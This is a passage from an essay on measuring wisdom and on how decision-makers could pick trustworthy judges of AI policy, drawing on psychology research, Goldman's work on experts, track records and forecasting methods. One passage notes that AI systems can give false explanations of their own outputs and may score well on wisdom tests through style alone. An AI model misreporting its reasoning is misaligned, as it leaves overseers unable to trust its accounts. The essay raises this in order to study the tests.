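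Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, found much the same with 4,463 people. They asked participants to recall a particular difficulty at work or with another person and report how they had thought about it. Self-deception and the wish to make a good impression distorted people's answers to questionnaires that asked them to describe themselves in general, but did not seem to distort their answers about particular events. People were only modestly consistent across situations or over time, however, and the researchers warn that measuring somebody once may not be enough.

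A critic could conclude that there are no wise people, only wise moments. That would be too quick, because an average over many occasions can be stable even if each occasion is not. If *r* is the correlation between scores on two single occasions, the correlation between two averages, each taken over *k* occasions, is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = .48, averages over five quarrels would correlate at about .82, and averages over ten would reach .90. Psychologists find the same with personality traits. An extravert is sometimes quiet at parties, but over a year she talks more than most people.

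Some of the variation may also reflect good sense. A woman who seeks a compromise with her sister over Christmas but not with a man who has hit her would score lower on compromise in the second conflict, but that wouldn't make her less wise. The scoring treats all five themes as desirable in every conflict, whereas a wise person would judge which ones the situation called for.

The evidence is compatible with wisdom being a stable ability, but it gives little support to relying on a wise person's judgment on any one occasion. A prime minister deciding on a slowdown treaty may get a single memo from an adviser who is tired, frightened or angry that week. It would be sensible to ask several advisers or, if the treaty can wait, to ask the same one again a month later.

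### The common wisdom model and its critics

By 2019 psychologists had so many definitions of wisdom that they often could not tell whether they were studying the same thing. A group of them met in Toronto that July to settle their disputes, guided by a survey of researchers in the field. They published the resulting common wisdom model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). Grossmann was the lead author, and his co-authors included Monika Ardelt, the Berlin group's critic.

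The first part of the model is moral grounding, which means balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing the truth and aiming at the common good. The second is what the group calls perspectival metacognition, or good habits of thinking about one's own thinking. A person with these habits considers the context, takes several perspectives, looks at short-term and long-term effects, reflects, and knows the limits of her knowledge. Aldwin, Igarashi and Levenson (2020) place the model squarely in the tradition of *phronesis*.

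This fairly describes somebody we might want to consult about AI. The moral part excludes a clever adviser who cares only about promoting herself. But the model requires a wise person to pursue the truth, and people who sincerely pursue it often fail to find it.

Critics mostly objected that the model left something out. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, wanted it to include the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Judith Glück thought it left out emotion. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020), she uses herself as an example. After 20 years of research, she can probably give an answer to a life problem that raters would score as wise, but she still has moments when she yells and slams doors, or would like to. She thinks the model describes wise reasoning very well but does not explain wise behavior.

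She also doubts that the survey behind the model, which kept whatever most researchers agreed on, captures all of wisdom. Ten years earlier, Jeste, Ardelt and colleagues had asked 30 experts to rate 47 characteristics from 1 to 9 for their importance to wisdom. Empathy averaged 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0, but neither became a component of the common model.

Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020), in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom*, replied that a shared model lets researchers combine what they learn. Glück had already pointed out that the field had a common model, the Berlin one, when she joined it in 1999, and became richer when other models appeared. She seems right that emotion matters, and it could matter for advice on AI too, because knowing in the abstract that she has limits doesn't help an adviser much if she can't feel when she has reached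 them.

Glück's more important point is that it is hard to tell whether a model of wisdom is correct. Psychologists can test a model of intelligence by writing problems with known solutions, but she says we would need a lot of wisdom ourselves to recognize the wise solution to a truly complex problem. She proposes comparing models with what ordinary people think, what experts think, predictions from theory (such as how wisdom should change with age) and the results of thought experiments. These checks are sensible, but none compares a wise person's judgments with what later happened.

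### Whether wise reasoners are more accurate

Wise reasoning seems likely to improve accuracy. People who know the limits of their knowledge should be less overconfident, and listening to others should alert them to facts they have missed. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which used guided conversations with a language model to try to make people humbler, cites earlier research in which intellectually humbler people judged and forecast more accurately.

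This is encouraging, but humility is only one part of wise reasoning, and a correlation doesn't show that humility causes accuracy. People who follow the news closely might be both humbler and more accurate because they have often seen confident predictions fail. In that case, making someone humbler would not improve their forecasts.

*Training for Wisdom* includes a more direct test, involving participants who were in conflict with someone close to them after the month of diaries. The results suggest that third-person writing and gains in wise reasoning brought their predictions of how they would feel about that person closer to how they did feel. This is evidence that wise reasoning can go with accurate prediction. But someone predicting her feelings about her sister has decades of experience with those feelings and finds out within weeks whether she was right, while someone making predictions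 about AI in 2050 has neither advantage.

The questionnaires may also miss the kind of doubt that matters for calibration, which depends on how sure people are. Grossmann and Kross asked people how certain they were of their own answers and counted certainty against them. In the third experiment, this item was unrelated or even slightly opposed to the rest of the scale, so they left it out. People who said they needed more information and had considered everyone's perspective were no less sure of themselves than other people.

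The number of outcomes people foresee is also a poor guide to their accuracy. Suppose Nadia lists four ways the slowdown treaty could turn out, including collapse, and thinks them equally likely, while Tom mentions only collapse and is 90 percent sure of it. Nadia would get the higher mark for recognizing change. On the Brier score, where lower is better, her 25 percent forecast of collapse would score 0.56 if the treaty collapsed and 0.06 if it survived, while Tom's forecast would score 0.01 and 0.81. Over many such predictions, Tom would do better than Nadia if the events he expected happened more than 57.5 percent of the time, the midpoint between their two forecasts. He might meet that standard even if he were a bigot who never listened to anyone. He might also be wildly overconfident, and we would have to look at his record to find out.

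None of these experiments compared people's wise-reasoning scores with the accuracy of their predictions about AI or society. Grossmann studied predictions about society separately, as leader of the Forecasting Collaborative, which published its results in 2023. Teams of social scientists received past data and predicted, month by month for a year, how measures such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias would change in the United States during the pandemic. On average, they were no more accurate than a sample of the public or simple statistical models, such as one that predicts the historical average. The teams that did better tended to have expertise in the subject, include people from several disciplines, use simpler models and base their predictions on past data.

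This was not a test of wisdom, but it bears on what wisdom could contribute. Social scientists know a great deal about polarization, but on average that knowledge didn't help them much. A wise person in their position might have noticed that she had no good reason to expect to beat a formula, and used the formula. That humility would make her more accurate without giving her any insight into society. This approach would help less with AI if current trends break.

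In recorded interviews for the World After COVID project, which Grossmann also led, leading behavioral and social scientists predicted how the pandemic would change society and said what wisdom people would need to get through it. According to the University of Waterloo's *New research shows we can train ourselves to be wise*, Grossmann said these scientists recommended the same things he studies, such as recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and considering both short-term and long-term consequences.

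The experts' recommendations are not evidence that these habits made anyone's predictions more accurate. Researchers could look for that evidence by scoring how wisely each scientist reasoned in the 2020 interviews and then checking that scientist's predictions against what happened. Many of the predictions would probably be too vague to score, though, and a few dozen people would be too few to detect a modest effect. A better design would ask several hundred people for probabilities on questions about AI that will be resolved within two years, score their reasoning on the same questions, and test whether the wiser reasoners had better Brier scores after controlling for intelligence and knowledge of AI. Even a clear result would apply only to the predictive part of judging AI.

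### What wise machines reveal about the tests

Some researchers want to build wisdom into AI itself. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Grossmann and Yoshua Bengio, argue that we need wisdom for intractable problems. Such problems, which clearly include AI policy, are ones in which, for example, the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities that aren't arbitrary, or the situation is far outside anyone's experience.

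They think people handle such problems with two kinds of strategy. Some apply to the problem itself, such as the rule of thumb "avoid the worst case". Others are metacognitive and help people choose between conflicting rules. In one example, a leading heart specialist could follow either "trust your judgment" or "trust people who know more". She realizes that a junior colleague knows the patient's history better, and asks him. They thought AI systems at the time were particularly bad at metacognitive strategies and often made up an answer when they should have admitted ignorance. They expect wiser systems to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer.

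Johnson and colleagues suggest testing a machine's wisdom by starting with the tests psychologists use on people. Researchers would write new, more detailed versions of the problems, since the originals may be in the machine's training data, and human raters or other AI models would score the answers. Johnson and colleagues want a benchmark to assess the reasoning as well as the result. They also say there is no substitute for seeing how a system performs in the real world.

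In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in *The Ethicist*, a column in The New York Times. So if a language model gets top marks on all five themes of wise reasoning when we ask it about the slowdown treaty, it may be wise, or the test may reward a way of writing.

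The second conclusion is more plausible. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of text, including many thoughtful essays and probably descriptions of the scoring system. A model can easily write a paragraph that acknowledges uncertainty, another on what each side wants and a third on how things might change. If we asked it to argue for joining the treaty and then against, it could probably produce two answers with equally high marks. We then couldn't use the marks to determine whether its judgment on the treaty was any good.

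A defender of the test could point out that a good lawyer can also argue both sides without lacking judgment. But we don't judge a lawyer's wisdom by her speeches for clients. We would want to know what she advises when nobody has told her which side to take, and whether she turns out to be right.

The defender could also say that the test was designed for people, and that a high score means more from a person, since someone who describes her colleague's fears at length has at least thought about them. This is partly right, but Glück's example of the slammed doors shows that people, too, can give good answers and behave badly. A written answer doesn't reliably show the reasoning behind it either. Johnson and colleagues point out that AI systems can give false explanations of their outputs, and that people explaining their own decisions may be making up a plausible story afterward. So machines'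 high scores should lower our confidence in high-scoring people at least a little, and by a lot if those people answered at home, where a language model could have written the answers.

We could find out how much the tests depend on style by changing one thing at a time. First, we could delete phrases such as "nobody can be certain" from a model's answer about the treaty, leaving the advice and reasons unchanged. If the marks fell sharply, the raters were rewarding the phrases. Then we could change a fact in the question, so that inspectors have already caught one signatory conducting a secret training run. A good adviser would reconsider whether to sign, or at least ask for stronger inspections. If the model's advice stayed the same and its marks stayed high, the test would be missing a serious flaw in the advice. We should try the same changes on human advisers, some of whom would do no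 better.

A machine that failed these tests could still be useful. The prime minister's adviser might ask it for considerations she had overlooked, find two good ones in a list of twenty, and make the decision herself. To let it decide, she would need evidence about its accuracy as well as its manner of reasoning. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), a study of AI agents faced with conflicting information, indicates by its title that a system can be accurate without being humble. A system that never admits it could be wrong might judge whether inspectors can detect a secret training run more accurately than one that expresses doubt about everything.

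## How anyone could recognize a wise judge of AI's future

Even if some people are wise judges of AI's future, a prime minister who wants to consult one has to find one among the many researchers, forecasters, campaigners and retired statesmen who offer opinions. Psychologists' tests of wisdom won't identify a wise judge, since a language model could probably write answers that earn top marks. She has to rely on her own judgment to choose an adviser, though she is seeking advice because she doubts that judgment.

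### The doctor and the pretender

The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*. Critias defines temperance as knowing what one knows and what one does not know, and Socrates asks what use that would be. He argues that a temperate man could tell a real doctor from an impostor only if he were a doctor himself, because he would have to examine cases of health and disease to find out whether the doctor spoke truly and acted rightly. Socrates concludes more generally that a person can recognize only his "fellow-artist", in W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation.

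Socrates regrets this, because a city whose people could recognize knowledge would be very well run. They would do only what they knew how to do and leave everything else to those who understood it. The prime minister may be aware that she cannot judge a treaty to slow down AI. That is a good reason to consult somebody, but it doesn't help her choose whom.

In Swartwood's similar dilemma about wise teachers, a learner will find one only by luck unless she already has the feedback she wanted from the teacher. She can't solve this by going to people with narrower skills. One friend may give good advice about kindness and another about money, but neither has shown that he knows what to do when being kind costs a lot of money.

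The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls a closely related puzzle the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need moral advice from others, but the rest of us do, and we know too little to tell whether advice about a complicated case is correct. We therefore can't tell who the experts are. Cholbi thinks this problem is insurmountable, whether or not moral experts exist.

These arguments are weaker than they seem, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A weak chess player who would never have thought of a grandmaster's move can often see why it is good once somebody plays out the next few moves. The prime minister may not have noticed that the draft treaty exempts military laboratories, but when an adviser tells her, she can check the draft. The same is true of some questions about values. Gandhi's critic had not noticed that his own principle would let a man get somebody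 else to kill a snake for him, but people less wise than Gandhi can see that this is absurd. If one adviser keeps showing the prime minister things like this and another never does, she has a reason to prefer the first.

However, she can check only some of what she hears. She could not check a claim about how fast algorithms will improve, for example, and a good salesman can also make people feel that everything has become clear.

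The Berlin wisdom paradigm offers a much more optimistic view. Baltes and Staudinger list seven properties of wisdom that Baltes drew from philosophy and cultural history. The last is that wisdom, though hard to achieve and to define, is "easily recognized when manifested". They also report that ordinary people share a fairly specific idea of what wisdom means.

But the list of properties describes what people have believed about wisdom, and they could be wrong. People who easily picked out the wrong people as wise would also believe that wisdom is easy to recognize. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, point out that people have at different times treated gurus, priests, philosophers, shamans and charismatic leaders as moral experts, so it cannot be very easy to pick out the right ones. Wisdom is also supposed to be easy to recognize only "when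 manifested". Someone who says the right thing to a grieving friend may show her wisdom within minutes, but a wise decision about AI might not look wise for thirty years.

### What a layperson can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up Plato's problem in a more practical form. A layperson hears two supposed experts contradict each other, has no time to become an expert herself, and wants to know which of them to trust. Goldman thinks she could use five kinds of evidence:

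- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- whether other experts agree with her
- what people qualified to assess experts think of her, including the degrees they have awarded her
- her interests and biases
- her track record.

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policy makers ask nearly the same five questions. Answering them takes only the everyday social judgment we use to decide whom to believe when we can't evaluate the claims ourselves.

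Goldman was writing mainly about experts who know facts. According to Bina and colleagues, track records, qualifications, reputation and expert consensus are poor ways to identify moral experts, because we can use them only if we already agree on how to tell when such an expert is right. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can evaluate other experts in it. Outsiders have no test of their own and cannot borrow one from a connected field. Morality is a plausible example.

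A government could test whether inspectors can detect a secret training run by conducting one and seeing whether they notice. There is no such test for whether an adviser gives the right weight to deaths from AI accidents and deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Goldman's evidence should therefore be more useful for judging an adviser's predictions than her values.

Nguyen thinks we have some ways of finding experts even on a cognitive island, but he warns about what he calls runaway echo chambers, in which people with poor judgment choose bad experts whose advice makes their judgment worse. For instance, a man convinced that AI will kill everyone may look for an adviser who takes the danger as seriously as he does. The adviser teaches him to regard doubters as naive, so he will choose an even more extreme adviser next time. Someone who thinks the danger is science fiction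 can go wrong in the same way.

### Arguments and how people answer criticism

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can support an expert's conclusion for a layperson. She may be able to see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. More often she cannot, but she can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert has a reply to every piece of evidence her opponent offers, and the opponent never replies to hers, the layperson can infer that the first expert probably knows more. Goldman calls this only an indicator. He warns that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of knowledge, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them.

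Doing well in a debate about AI is weak evidence of good judgment, because it is too easy to find something to say. People who believe that AI cannot possibly be dangerous, or that catastrophe is certain, will have an answer to every objection. A more careful judge sometimes says "I hadn't thought of that" or "I don't know", and most viewers will think she lost. Viewers may also see changing her mind as weakness, even when new evidence required it.

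The prime minister could learn more by asking each adviser to write the best case for the other's view, and then asking the other whether it is fair. An adviser who thinks people worry about AI only because of films will fail, and the prime minister doesn't need to know any machine learning to find that out, because his rival will tell her. The rival might be unfair, so a panel of people who share the rival's view would be better. Passing would show that an adviser understands the disagreement, but not that his own view is right.

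Swartwood answers his own dilemma by looking for people who have done what he calls comprehensive reflection, meaning they have compared their judgments about many cases and examined how they reached them. We can check for this without already being wise. Bina and colleagues make a similar suggestion, using six capacities that Schaefer and Savulescu attribute to reliable moral judges: logic, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, openness to changing one's mind, an understanding of other people's situations, and the ability to avoid bias.

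This is a good way to reject people, since an adviser who contradicts himself, gets basic facts about AI wrong and cannot imagine why anybody would disagree is unlikely to be wise. It is much less useful for choosing among those who remain. Ruth and Omar, who gave opposite advice on the slowdown treaty in answers that deserved the same high marks, would probably both pass.

An interview is also not enough to show how a person reflects, because any ambitious adviser who is asked when she last changed her mind can describe a harmless mistake from years ago. It is better to read what she wrote at the time. If she supported an AI project in print and later, before anybody forced her to, published an explanation of what she had overlooked, she has shown a good habit, even though it hurt her reputation somewhat. Clara would have no such record, because she lost her doubts about her AI company without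 being able to name a fact or argument that removed them.

### Reputation and numbers

The prime minister could ask other people who is wise instead of judging the candidates herself. The Berlin researchers did this to find their nominees, who scored at least as well as the clinical psychologists. Of the 156 people considered, 21 made the final list.

It is reassuring that the nominees also scored well on the test, since we would not expect that if people had chosen them for being rich or amusing. But the people who nominate and the people who rate answers belong to the same culture, and both may be impressed by the same thoughtful way of talking. People can also only nominate someone they know of, so a night nurse could be wiser than anybody on the list and never be considered.

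Bias would also be a problem for a panel asked to name the wisest judges of AI. Most people qualified to sit on it have strong opinions about AI, and they would naturally find people who share those opinions wiser.

Goldman uses probability to work out when agreement is worth something. Suppose Xavier says that a certain adviser is wise, and later Yasmin says so too. The odds that the adviser is wise should then go up by the factor

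P(Xavier says so | wise) / P(Xavier says so | not wise) × P(Yasmin says so | wise, and Xavier has said so) / P(Yasmin says so | not wise, and Xavier has said so).

Suppose Xavier and Yasmin are each twice as likely to praise a wise adviser as an unwise one, and they judge independently. Each fraction is then 2, so praise from both multiplies the odds that the adviser is wise by 4. Praise from ten such people would multiply them by 1,024. But if Yasmin always repeats what Xavier says, she is as likely to repeat him when he is wrong as when he is right. The second fraction is then 1, and her opinion adds nothing, nor would the opinions of a thousand others who repeat him. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers.

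People's agreement can count even if they don't work in isolation. If Yasmin listens to Xavier's reasons, thinks of objections he missed and finds that they fail, her agreement has some value because she might have caught a mistake.

Hundreds of prominent people signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. How much that should impress us depends on how many of them reached this view independently and how many trusted a famous colleague. The same applies to people at an AI company who all think its systems are safe. Laypeople can rarely find this out in detail, but they can notice whether the people who agree also share an employer, a funder or a circle of friends.

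For the same reason, the prime minister should pay special attention to praise from opponents. If a campaigner for a ban on advanced AI says the fairest person he has dealt with is a lobbyist on the other side, the campaigner is unlikely to be repeating his friends' views or acting out of self-interest.

### Interests and loyalties

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavorable conclusions appeared in 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies might pay mainly for studies of their most promising drugs, but a patient would be foolish to ignore the difference.

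An adviser's interests are often easier to discover than her competence. The prime minister can ask who pays her, whether she owns shares in an AI company and where she hopes to work next. But many people who know most about the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. The companies' critics have interests too, since an organization that warns of disaster may raise less money if people worry less. As Goldman says, evidence of bias helps us choose between two experts only if one is noticeably more biased than the other. He adds that a bias shared by a whole field is harder for an outsider to detect.

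Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers from almost a hundred countries. Almost 40 percent thought that philosophers have superior analytical skills in moral matters, and almost 50 percent thought that philosophers also know better what is right to do on particular occasions. They may be correct, but they were judging their own profession, and we would trust the result more if it had come from people outside it.

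Loyalty to a group can distort judgment as much as money can, and it leaves fewer records. One way to look for it is to ask an adviser about several issues that have little to do with one another, such as whether AI could cause human extinction, whether companies should pay for the books they use in training, and how much electricity data centers consume. If her answers always match those of her political or professional friends, she may have adopted theirs. They could also match because all of them have reasoned well, so a match is only a reason to look more closely. It is more telling if she has disagreed with her own side and lost something by it. But people also make sacrifices for foolish beliefs, so this is evidence that she is sincere but not that she is wise.

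We might also want to know how the judge lives. Driver (2013), in *Moral expertise*, warns that expertise in action does not imply expertise in judgment. A generous and patient grandmother may have poor judgment about treaties. But her good character makes her somewhat less likely to give advice she knows to be bad.

### What a track record can show

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He answers Socrates by observing that laypeople may be unable to judge a claim at one time but find it obvious at another. In 2001 an ordinary person had no idea whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anybody standing in the street there on that day will know. If somebody repeatedly gets such predictions right, we can tell that she has special knowledge even if we lack it ourselves. Patients can recognize a good doctor in the same way, by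 seeing whether people get better.

It takes many questions to tell a good judge from a guesser. Suppose the judge is right about yes-or-no questions 70 percent of the time and the guesser is right half the time. If we want at most a 5 percent chance of accepting the guesser and at least an 80 percent chance of accepting the judge, we need about 37 independent questions. Accepting anyone who gets 24 or more right gives the guesser a 4.9 percent chance of passing and the judge an 81 percent chance. With only ten questions, we would have to require nine right answers to stay under the 5 percent limit, and the good judge would manage that only 15 percent of the time. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time is also useful, but it takes about 150 questions to tell her from a guesser.

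Nobody has made 37 major decisions about advanced AI and seen how they turned out. Forecasts are more common, but they may not be independent. Someone who correctly believes that AI will improve quickly could get 30 questions about test scores right because of that one belief, so her success would be closer to one right answer than to 30.

Picking the best record from a large group is also risky. Suppose 100 people offer to advise the government, and five of them are right 70 percent of the time while the rest are guessing. If all 100 answer 37 questions, about four of the good judges will pass, and so will four or five of the guessers. More than half of those who passed would have no skill, but each could show the government an impressive record.

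Goldman's partial answer is that many questions have far more than two possible answers. When engineers first tried to land a spacecraft on the moon, they could have chosen countless sequences of steps, so nobody thinks they succeeded by guessing. If an adviser said two years in advance which safeguard in a particular AI system would fail, and how, that one success would be better evidence than a dozen correct yes-or-no answers. But thousands of people make predictions about AI, and some specific ones will come true by luck, so the adviser should have to show us her other predictions too.

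Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is the largest question and the hardest one to use for comparing judges. Suppose that one judge gives a 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 2 percent. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the pessimist will have given that outcome a probability of 80 percent and the optimist 98 percent, so our odds should move toward the optimist by a factor of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. If we trusted them equally at first, we should then be about 55 percent confident in the optimist. Even if both made the same forecasts again every ten years, it would take 15 decades without a catastrophe to make us 95 percent confident. A catastrophe would move the odds toward the pessimist by a factor of 10.

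The prime minister would learn more by asking about smaller disasters. Suppose the pessimist gives a 40 percent chance that an AI accident will kill at least 100 people within three years, and the optimist gives 5 percent. If no such accident happens, the evidence favors the optimist by a factor of about 1.6. Five such results on unrelated questions would favor him by a factor of about 10, but they would show only that he judges ordinary accidents well.

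Goldman adds that once we have identified a few experts by their track records, they can vouch for others, and we can place some trust in the people they train. This is a reasonable way to find good forecasters of AI, but it is less useful for finding good judges of what to do about AI, because we have no group of proven judges to start from.

### Testing judges when nobody knows the answer

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that does not require right answers. They call it the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, after themselves and the statistician William Cochran. An expert should treat different cases differently and the same case in the same way, so the index divides the first quality, discrimination, by a measure of inconsistency. One common version is

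index = variance between different cases / variance between repeated judgments of the same case.

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. Suppose a judge rates the danger of three AI systems from 0 to 100, then rates them again a month later under new names and with reworded descriptions. She gives the first system 20 and then 30, the second 50 and then 60, and the third 80 and then 90. Her average ratings are 25, 55 and 85, which have a variance of 900. We multiply this by 2 because she rated each system twice. The variance between her two ratings of the same system is 50, so her index is 1,800/50, or 36. Another judge gives the systems 40 and 60, 50 and 70, and 60 and 50. His index is about 0.3, since his ratings of the same system differ more than his ratings of different systems do.

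Someone who gives the same AI system two very different ratings without having learned anything new can't be much good at judging whether AI will go well, since at least one of the ratings is wrong. An adviser on AI could easily have this problem without knowing it, because wise reasoning varies a good deal from one occasion to the next. A government could test for it by having every candidate rate the same systems in an afternoon and again a month later.

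But a high index does not show that someone is a good judge. Somebody who rated the danger of AI systems by the length of their descriptions would score very well if each description stayed the same length in both sessions, and so would somebody who thought that everything from a particular country was dangerous. The index also falls when people change their minds between the sessions for a good reason. We can use it to rule out judges who are erratic or who say much the same about everything, but not to decide which of the others to trust.

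Reciprocal scoring, which the Forecasting Research Institute used in its 2022 tournament, is an attempt to get closer to accuracy. Two groups of skilled people consider the same question separately. Each person predicts the other group's median answer and scores better the closer she comes. If the median is 6 percent and she predicted 4 percent, her squared error is 0.02², or 0.0004.

The idea is that if someone predicting another group's answer believes the group is competent and honestly looking for the truth, her best way to predict the answer is to look for the truth herself. This method can be used for questions whose answers we will never learn, such as how likely an accident would have been under a treaty that a country did not sign. It also fits Socrates' remark that craftsmen can recognize each other.

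The method's weakness is that both groups may make the same mistake. If nearly everyone wrongly believes that AI systems will always show warning signs before they become dangerous, those who share the belief will score very well, and a person who sees the flaw will score well only if she predicts that the others will miss it. So the method may reward people for knowing what their colleagues think. Someone also has to choose the two groups. The Institute could choose superforecasters by their records, but nobody has a comparable list of people who are good at weighing values against each other.

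### Two advisers

Suppose an energy minister must decide whether AI systems may run the national electricity grid without a human operator's approval. Letting them do so would lower bills and prevent many small blackouts, but a fault might black out the whole country. Helen, who used to run the agency that licenses medicines, advises keeping the operators for now. Marcus, who founded a research institute on technology policy, advises removing them within a year. Both are clever, have read the same reports and say they have thought hard about the other side.

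The minister's staff spend two months looking into them and find the following:

| | Helen | Marcus | How an adviser could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Published 60 yes-or-no forecasts about AI in advance and got 41 right | Mentions four impressive successes but kept no list | Publish under many names and reveal only the best list |
| Changes of mind | Approved an AI system for checking prescriptions, then wrote an article on why that was a mistake | Says he changes his mind constantly, but has given the same advice for six years | Confess to something harmless |
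| Endorsements | Six, two of them from companies she had fined | Forty, thirty of them from people his institute has paid | Exchange praise with friends |
| Interests | No financial stake, but owes her reputation to blocking unsafe drugs | A third of his institute's income comes from a maker of grid software | Hide the payments |
| Repeated cases | Rates different cases very differently and the same case alike | Gives nearly every case between 45 and 55 out of 100 | Apply one simple rule to everything |
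| Manner | Blunt, and sometimes takes a day to answer | Fluent, courteous and quick to admit uncertainty | Practice |

In a half-hour meeting, the minister would probably have preferred Marcus, who sounds humbler than Helen and would do better on a test that rewarded people for mentioning other viewpoints and the limits of their knowledge. But anyone can learn to talk like this, and Marcus has had a lot of practice. Helen's forecasts are far better evidence. Someone who was guessing would get at least 41 of 60 right less than 1 percent of the time. Marcus's four successes are weak evidence, because he may have made 100 other predictions that he has forgotten.

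The minister still has to check that Helen's forecasts were difficult. If two-thirds of the questions were about whether something unlikely would happen, she could have got 40 right by saying no every time. The minister should also check that Helen put her name to her forecasts in advance. A dishonest adviser could publish guesses under 100 different names and keep only the five or so that passed a test like the one with 37 questions.

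Praise from companies that Helen fined is hard to fake, since they have no obvious reason to flatter her. The praise is worth nothing if she is about to join one of them. Marcus's ratings show that he either does not distinguish safe cases from dangerous ones or does not want to commit himself. His financial interest in the grid software also counts against him, though the minister knows about it partly because he disclosed it. Helen's pride in having blocked unsafe drugs might make her too cautious, and a register of financial interests would not reveal that.

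The minister therefore has good reason to trust Helen more about what will probably happen. Marcus could still be right about the grid, because people with worse judgment are sometimes right and Helen's forecasts were about AI in general, not power stations.

She has much less reason to trust Helen's values. Suppose both advisers agreed that removing the operators would prevent 20 small blackouts a year but create a 1 percent chance each year of a week-long national blackout. They could still disagree about whether that was worth it, and 60 good forecasts would not show whose answer was better. The minister can ask each of them about comparable risks, such as dams and chemical plants, and check whether their answers are consistent. She can also ask what they would say if they were in the poorest tenth of households by income, or depended on a ventilator at home. If Marcus has never considered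 the people on ventilators, that counts against him. If he has considered them and still thinks cheaper electricity would save more lives, she has to decide for herself whether he is weighing those lives correctly, and a minister with bad values would feel just as sure of her answer.
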